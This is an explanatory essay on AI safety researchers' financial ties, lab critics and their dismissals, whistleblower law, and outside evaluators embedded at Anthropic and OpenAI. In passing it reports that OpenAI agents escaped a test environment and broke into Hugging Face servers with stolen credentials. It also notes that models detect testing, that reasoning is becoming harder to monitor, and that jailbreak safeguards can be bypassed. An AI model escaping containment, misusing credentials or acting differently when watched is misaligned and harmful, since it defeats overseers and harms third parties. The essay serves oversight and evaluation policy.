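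Researchers can keep financial ties to a lab after they leave. Barnes still held OpenAI shares after leaving, and sold them all to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only at certain times and didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any equity.

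Carlsmith made the opposite choice and accepted Anthropic equity, at least for now. He acknowledges that a decision in favour of safety could cost him money, but he also values what he could donate and the security and freedom the money would give him and his family. Another Anthropic employee with equity said its value had almost no effect on decisions at work, and that friends, status and a stable job were much stronger sources of bias. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both may be right, in which case selling the shares would remove only part of the bias.

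Shares are a large part of total pay at a lab, so if only safety staff had to refuse equity, they would earn far less than the people who make its models more capable. Carlsmith warns that this could push strong researchers with a moderate interest in safety into capabilities work. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid that and remove their stake in the share price, but they would still fear losing a well-paid job.

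Barnes names other pressures that discourage researchers from criticising labs. Confidentiality agreements cover what they saw inside the labs. A lab can also become less keen to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues, without legal action. Selling shares removes none of these pressures, and an evaluator that needs access to the labs' models is especially exposed to them.

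### Donations from lab employees

Lab employees also send money to nonprofits, and Anthropic multiplies some of it. According to an employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, relatively early staff can pledge up to 50% of their equity to charity and the company adds three dollars for every dollar. Later staff can pledge up to 25%, matched one to one. The most a charity can receive is

pledged share × (1 + match) × value of the employee's stake

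This is twice the value of the whole stake for an early employee (0.5 × 4) and half its value for a later one (0.25 × 2).

The sums could be very large by the standards of this field. If an early employee with a stake worth $22.5 million qualified for the larger match and pledged the maximum, charities would receive $45 million, more than four years of CAISI's funding. The pledges can go to any qualifying charity, and much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI.

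There seems to be no public total for what safety groups have received. The same employee said in late 2025 that colleagues had made very substantial arrangements, most of them confidential, which would probably begin to produce results in 2026. Many had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more of their stock options, partly for tax reasons and partly hoping to give more later. Another commenter thought this was a mistake because the money would be useless if it arrived after a catastrophe.

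METR accepts donations from individual lab employees, but Barnes says it excludes senior decision-makers and keeps these donations below half of its funding. It takes no payment from labs for evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. METR needs donations partly to pay people who might otherwise join a lab, so money earned at labs may help it compete with them for staff.

Excluding senior decision-makers is sensible because a chief executive who was also a major donor could easily put pressure on METR. A few dozen ordinary employees would find it much harder to coordinate such pressure, and some of them may want METR to be hard on their employer.

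The limit of half is less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator gets 45% of its budget from Anthropic employees, whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares. If the shares lost half their value and donations fell in proportion, the evaluator would lose more than a fifth of its income. A report that delayed an important model could lower the share price, so the evaluator would have a financial reason to hope it found nothing serious. Under the larger match, three quarters of the money comes from the company, so a limit on employee donations protects independence only if it also counts the match.

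### The case for doing safety research inside a lab

Anthropic argues that it must stay at the frontier to do useful safety work. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's reasoning, risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

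Carlsmith adds that a frontier company can show the industry how to test for danger, credibly share any evidence of danger it finds, and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. He thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, although he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

Karnofsky gives an example of what safety staff can do inside a company. Under the old RSP, Anthropic needed to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for such requests. Other teams then had to fit the classifiers into the live product, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get companies that resell Claude to run them too. An outside researcher could have invented the classifiers but could not have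 made those teams use them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP.

People disagree about how much safer this made anyone. Habryka thinks a person can still get past the protections of basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which isn't much for someone seriously trying to build a weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong. Karnofsky himself isn't sure the project was worth the effort.

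Some researchers may have joined Anthropic because of promises that it has since withdrawn. The commenter aysja wrote that many people had made career decisions on the understanding that Anthropic would pause if its models became too dangerous. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true but was surprised that people had given so few specific examples. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy would bind the company. If such assurances helped Anthropic recruit, part of its advantage over nonprofits came from a commitment that it kept for less than three years.

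Anthropic's argument justifies a strong safety team at each frontier lab, but it doesn't show how large the team should be. The thirtieth experienced researcher at Anthropic probably adds less than the first did, while the same person could be the only senior researcher in their specialty at a small nonprofit. Irving made a similar judgement when he left DeepMind for AISI.

Karnofsky's own account also shows why some of these people need to work elsewhere. The old RSP would have required very expensive protections, or even a pause, once Anthropic declared that a model had certain abilities. He writes that this put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Version 3 reduces the pressure by removing the automatic consequences, but Anthropic still loses money if it finds that a model is too dangerous to sell. Its safety staff are well placed to build protections, but it helps to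 have experienced people at METR or AISI, whose employers don't sell the model, judge whether those protections are good enough.

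## Safety staff who criticised OpenAI and Anthropic

Staff at a lab know more than anyone about how well its safeguards work, but they depend on the lab for their pay and their access to its models. A few have publicly criticised their employer anyway. Their cases suggest that working at a lab makes critics more credible on general questions but much less free to share details.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

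Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees stayed quiet because they were content or because they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

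Vox published the terms that month, and within about a week OpenAI released former staff from the promise and dropped its claim on vested equity. The company said it had never taken anyone's equity, but the threat could have worked without being carried out. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators cited the Vox report and asked OpenAI who received its whistleblowers' complaints. The company had already pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

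The change freed former staff to give opinions, but they still couldn't disclose confidential facts. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced in full. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The confidentiality agreements could explain this, but the group may also have had few damaging details to share.

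### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was not on either company's safety staff. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. In his view, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

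AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had received. Views don't measure how many people changed their minds. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had already been calling for regulation.

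Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building AI.

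Anthropic evidently lets senior staff voice serious alarm, and Joe Carlsmith voiced similar alarm when he joined. But this is an easy test of free speech, because the company has said for years that AI is dangerous. A harder test would be whether it tolerated an employee revealing that a particular model had failed a safety test that Anthropic hadn't disclosed.

Coxon's timing makes his sincerity easier to believe. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing and aimed to list as early as mid-October. Staff who stayed would keep earning shares that a listing makes much easier to sell, so someone who cared mainly about money would probably have waited to leave.

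### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's most serious recent accident. In July the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

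| Researcher | Earlier employers | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic, AISI | Monitoring models' reasoning, liaison with METR | How he communicated with METR |
| Jasmine Wang | AISI | Co-leading the safety cases programme | Access to an executive's email |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | Alignment tests, cross-company safety commitments | Talking too much to outside safety groups |

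On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They say Korbak tried to follow company policies that managers were still writing during the investigation. They also say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies. By their account, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

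OpenAI's account is firmer but much less detailed. The company first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", then told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In its public statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

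Wang's case supports that last point, since the reason she reports has nothing to do with METR. It is still odd that three colleagues lost their jobs at the same time for three different lapses. One investigation could have uncovered all three, or the stated reasons could have been a pretext, as Balesni believes. OpenAI has published no specifics and METR declined to comment, so outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

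Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak may have broken a rule while doing his job in good faith, especially if the rule was only a few weeks old. The dispute would then be mostly about whether the punishment was proportionate. His former colleagues would still not know which conversations with evaluators might get them fired.

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*: he had written a critical memo and refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Mowshowitz warns that this is only one side of the story. As in 2026, the company cites confidentiality while the researcher points to his dissent, and the evidence is not public.

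The three dismissed in 2026 feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in third-party evaluators.

### What their earlier employers lost

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Wang started a paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how far people can detect a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The lead authors were Korbak, who signed it as a member of AISI, and Balesni, who signed it as a member of Apollo. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025.

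AISI therefore lost a team leader and a researcher to OpenAI, and Apollo lost a founding member. An organisation as small as Apollo notices the loss of one experienced person. Balesni was among the first people there to notice that models could detect when someone was testing them. Geoffrey Irving has this kind of discovery in mind when he argues that lab staff underrate what outsiders can do.

The public gained something from Korbak's move from AISI to OpenAI. He could study why the newest Astra models had become harder to monitor, which he could hardly have done at AISI. METR's investigators also had a contact at OpenAI who knew from experience what evaluators need. A lab that hires an evaluator's staff may become easier to evaluate, at least while it encourages them to talk to their former colleagues. OpenAI lost some of that benefit when it dismissed Korbak.

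### David Robinson

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals, though no reports connect the two. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

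He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

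That last observation shows what a former insider can add. An outsider would have struggled to establish it, yet it reveals no trade secret, and OpenAI could easily rebut it by naming such a person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a reply from a spokesperson, who instead described plans for better security, monitoring and outside evaluation, and said that the company holds models back when it needs to.

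Robinson considered staying to fight for change, but he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" from launch to launch that they seldom had time to think about big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside. Holden Karnofsky's team at Anthropic, by contrast, got other departments to install expensive safeguards. But Karnofsky had a formal policy to point to and close ties to the leadership, so his influence may be a poor guide to what most safety staff can achieve.

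Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Professional help doesn't necessarily make a critic less honest, but it partly explains the attention an essay gets.

### How a job limits what people say

Confidentiality is the broadest limit because it lasts after the job ends. It typically covers unreleased models, test results and security weaknesses, the facts a regulator would most want. Even after their dismissal, Korbak and his colleagues wrote only in general terms that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI's leadership had also said publicly, and gave no technical explanation. They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a less monitorable design.

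OpenAI can no longer take back vested shares. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, $1 million has vested after one year and the other $3 million has not.

| Situation after one year | Under the old exit terms | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves and stays silent | loses $3 million | loses $3 million |
| Leaves and criticises | could lose $4 million | loses $3 million |
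| Stays and stays silent | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| Stays, criticises and is dismissed | could lose $4 million | loses $3 million |

Staff who have already decided to leave no longer directly lose shares for criticising their company, but those who want to stay can still lose $3 million if the criticism leads to dismissal. This favours criticism published as people leave, as in autumn 2026. That is bad for safety, because someone who still works at the company can check whether it fixed the problem.

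Vested shares also give a former employee a reason to want the company to do well, as Beth Barnes recognised when she sold hers.

Staff can also lose contact with colleagues. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. At the current pace of development, a safety researcher's knowledge goes out of date within months, and former colleagues are the main way to keep it current. If those colleagues are afraid to talk, the critic soon has to rely on old information.

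So far, the public claim that their dismissal has frightened people at OpenAI comes mainly from the three themselves. Open dissent had been common there before. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing", Wang's term for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. By Olson's count, that was almost twice the number of safety staff at the company, so many signatories must have worked on other things. Signing a petition is safer than writing an essay because a company can't easily dismiss 394 people. A large drop in signatures on the next petition would be better evidence of fear than the letter is.

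OpenAI publicly accused the three of a "significant breach of trust", which could also hurt their job prospects because hiring in this field depends on personal trust. An employer that handles secrets, such as AISI, may hesitate to hire them even if it doubts the accusation. But labs compete for staff, and California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Anthropic hired him.

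AISI's testers must also keep companies' secrets, and academics may depend on company funding. But specific criticism is particularly hard to publish from inside a lab, because staff have large unvested shareholdings and the lab controls the evidence.

### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason that is not illegal, or for no reason. "A Right to Warn" argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help its signatories much, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

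California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes that gap. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against an employee, or using a contract to silence one, when three conditions hold:

1. The employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own safety rules. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
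3. The employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

An employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the evidence. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

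Few of the autumn's public statements would have qualified for protection under SB 53. Coxon and Robinson addressed the public, which isn't on the law's list of recipients, and Coxon's pretraining job probably didn't count either. METR isn't on the list, so the law would not obviously protect what Korbak told it. Balesni's discussions with executives come closer to qualifying, but he would have to show that he had reported a specific danger and that this contributed to his dismissal. The three make no legal claim in their letter.

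California's older whistleblower law protects staff in any job, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence when reporting suspected lawbreaking. Neither law protects an employee who publishes an accurate account of a legal but dangerous decision.

The narrow list of recipients has a reasonable purpose, since a public report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. But with so few recipients, the public learns of a problem only if officials act on it or disclose it. Adding approved independent evaluators to the list would let staff consult experts without putting the details online.

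Congress could extend parts of California's approach to the whole country. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as a federal version of the California and New York framework for safety plans and incident reports.

### What former staff did next

| Critic | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI development |
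| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy research and advocacy in the nonprofit sector |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Said he was leaving the industry |

Only two of these six clearly added to independent work on AI. All six attracted press attention, so the list can't show what departing staff typically do. It does show that METR, AISI and the universities don't automatically gain when a lab loses someone. HeraldNet quotes Sharma doubting how far people let their values govern their actions, which sounds more like exhaustion than a plan to campaign.

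Most people who leave say little in public. Fortune's August 2024 list of departures from OpenAI included Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, neither of whom became a prominent critic. Some leavers may have stayed quiet because of confidentiality or hopes of another lab job, but others may have had no complaint or preferred research to argument. Steven Adler, however, called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" after leaving, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*.

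OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of criticism changing a company's conduct. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the exact terms that former staff and journalists had exposed. The critics had documents and made a specific demand that required very little of OpenAI.

Evidence on larger decisions is weaker. In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general allowed a restructuring but secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the restructuring, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security. The officials might have demanded the same terms without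 the former employees, but it probably helped that people who had worked at OpenAI could explain what the nonprofit's control was supposed to prevent.

It is harder to credit Coxon with a change. Four days after the resignation, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, but the Hugging Face break-in had already created strong pressure to do so, and Anthropic had already made a similar promise. Neither company stopped building more capable models, which is what Coxon had objected to.

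Public criticism seems to work best when it concerns a specific practice that outsiders can verify. Confidentiality makes such criticism rare. Working at a lab trains unusually well-informed critics, but most of the information that would make their expertise useful to the public stays confidential.

One way around this is to give a knowledgeable outsider formal authority inside the company. Paul Christiano, who has worked at both OpenAI and CAISI, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to that committee. Its members are much better placed than any journalist to find out why OpenAI dismissed the three, although they may not be free to publish the answer.

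## Outside evaluators given access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab but is paid by another organisation. Until 2026, anyone who wanted to study a frontier model during training usually had to join the company building it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders this access without hiring them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the model can cause harm before outsiders see it. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. In addition, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.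 But the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, since the problem arose much earlier in development than a pre-release test would have taken place.

METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

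### Anthropic's terms

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and compared its members to resident bank examiners, government inspectors who work inside large banks. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

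METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The loss of the company's veto over publication is a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. It did neither, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

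METR published its first big report under deeper access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's time to study a company with thousands of employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence affected. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster.

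A British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give MPs the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

This weakens one of the main safeguards against a friendly evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own view, which would also make it harder for companies to choose lenient evaluators. The November report falls short of this standard because outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning.

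### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it will study | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
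| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agrees about its own arrangement, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

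| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Material selected for each assessment |
| Length | Amodei promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None to Transluce or METR, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information |
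| Disclosing redactions | METR can say what they affected | Apollo and Transluce can say what they affected |
| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic clearly gives outside evaluators broader access than OpenAI does. But the two companies' redaction rights look similar, and these matter more to people outside the companies. Under Apollo's terms, however, OpenAI can't remove something simply because it is unfavourable.

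OpenAI's restrictions could hide important findings. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. Internal use is one of the main risks that embedding is supposed to cover. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside management will see them. Transluce can also appeal to that committee over disagreements with OpenAI about access or redactions.

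The other restriction covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of a technical report, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that staff know but nobody has written down. Still, after the October dismissals, staff may be more willing to talk to assessors through a channel the company has approved.

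### What this changes for a researcher

METR will be able to sample versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and decide for itself what to look for. Even Geoffrey Irving thought work like this was easiest to do inside a lab. Researchers can now do it while working for an outside organisation.

Embedding removes only one of the reasons to join a lab. Labs still pay more, and their own safety teams can change the systems that an outside assessor only examines. Embedding is also open to very few people. Apollo and METR have announced teams of six, compared with about 370 safety staff at the four labs in Olson's count. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the company used them to keep out a critic.

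The arrangement may help more with training staff. Evaluators lack people who have seen how a frontier model develops, and until now most people have learned that by working for a lab. Someone who returns to Apollo after four months at OpenAI can teach colleagues what they learned, as far as confidentiality allows.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies. Beth Barnes earlier described a rule that let ordinary lab employees donate up to a limit, but METR now says on its website that it accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its funding comes mainly from grants and other donations, with some income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. Even without the labs' money, it reported in August about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

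METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the labs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this is payment in kind, since the labs sell model use. Paying for the model use in its tests would be worse, because METR would be giving its donors' money to the company it was testing. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, and it would miss that subsidy.

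Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Anthropic investors. It paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof.

By contrast, under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the companies it evaluates pay it the market rate, the fee can't depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest step aside. This arrangement resembles ordinary auditing. It removes the incentive to reach a particular result for a higher fee, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again.

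Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its record half-year. Accenture would expand the field if it trained new evaluators, but if it is in a hurry, it will probably recruit from METR, Apollo and AISI. Some researchers now funded by donors or taxpayers would then work for a firm that Anthropic pays.

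### Access that the host can withdraw

METR is at Anthropic by invitation, unlike bank examiners, who are there by law and can't be thrown out by the bank. Gyges considers this the least of the arrangement's problems, but it affects all the others, because an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to be lenient.

METR's early conduct gives some reassurance. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this disagreement three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test.

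Publicity also gives an evaluator some protection, since METR could announce that Anthropic had sent it away. But a company is more likely to let a pilot end without renewing it, which it can explain as a change of plan. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating the broader assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independent assessments, can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

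### Sympathy, job offers and rotation

People who share an office for months tend to see things the same way, and METR's staff were close to the labs before they began working inside them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with ties like these would have to turn down the audit. That may be right, but in a field of about a thousand people, a rule that strict would exclude many of those able to do the work.

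Embedding evaluators also makes it easier for the host lab to recruit them. Hiring managers in this field prefer people they have worked with, and a lab can now watch six skilled evaluators work for months. OpenAI has already hired from Apollo and AISI. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times their salary during an assessment, and points out that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover pending offers, recent employment or past consulting.

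A lab could buy an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes an informal promise of a job at the lab much less reliable, because a lab's hiring plans can change in a year, though an evaluator may still hope to work there. The lab should bear as much of the burden as possible, for example by agreeing not to recruit anyone who has recently assessed it. Restricting only the evaluators' staff gives able people another reason to go straight to a lab.

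Bank regulators have dealt with both problems for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, moves the examiner in charge of a large bank to another post after about five years. This limits how attached an examiner can become to one bank, and a newcomer may question habits that the predecessor had stopped noticing. The drawback is that each new examiner needs a long time to understand a large bank. Under a separate federal law, a senior examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the regulator can't take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving.

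Evaluators would struggle to copy the rotation because they have so few staff. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If it placed six people at each of two labs and replaced them all after a year with colleagues who had worked at neither, it would need 24 people. Swapping the two teams would take only 12, but each team would arrive knowing the other lab's secrets.

### A few evaluators for every lab

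METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator who has seen several companies' safeguards can tell which are unusually weak. But Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from competitors, including OpenAI, where METR is also working.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most METR staff. These restrictions protect the companies, but they stop colleagues from comparing what they have seen. METR is also a tempting target for outsiders. It reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

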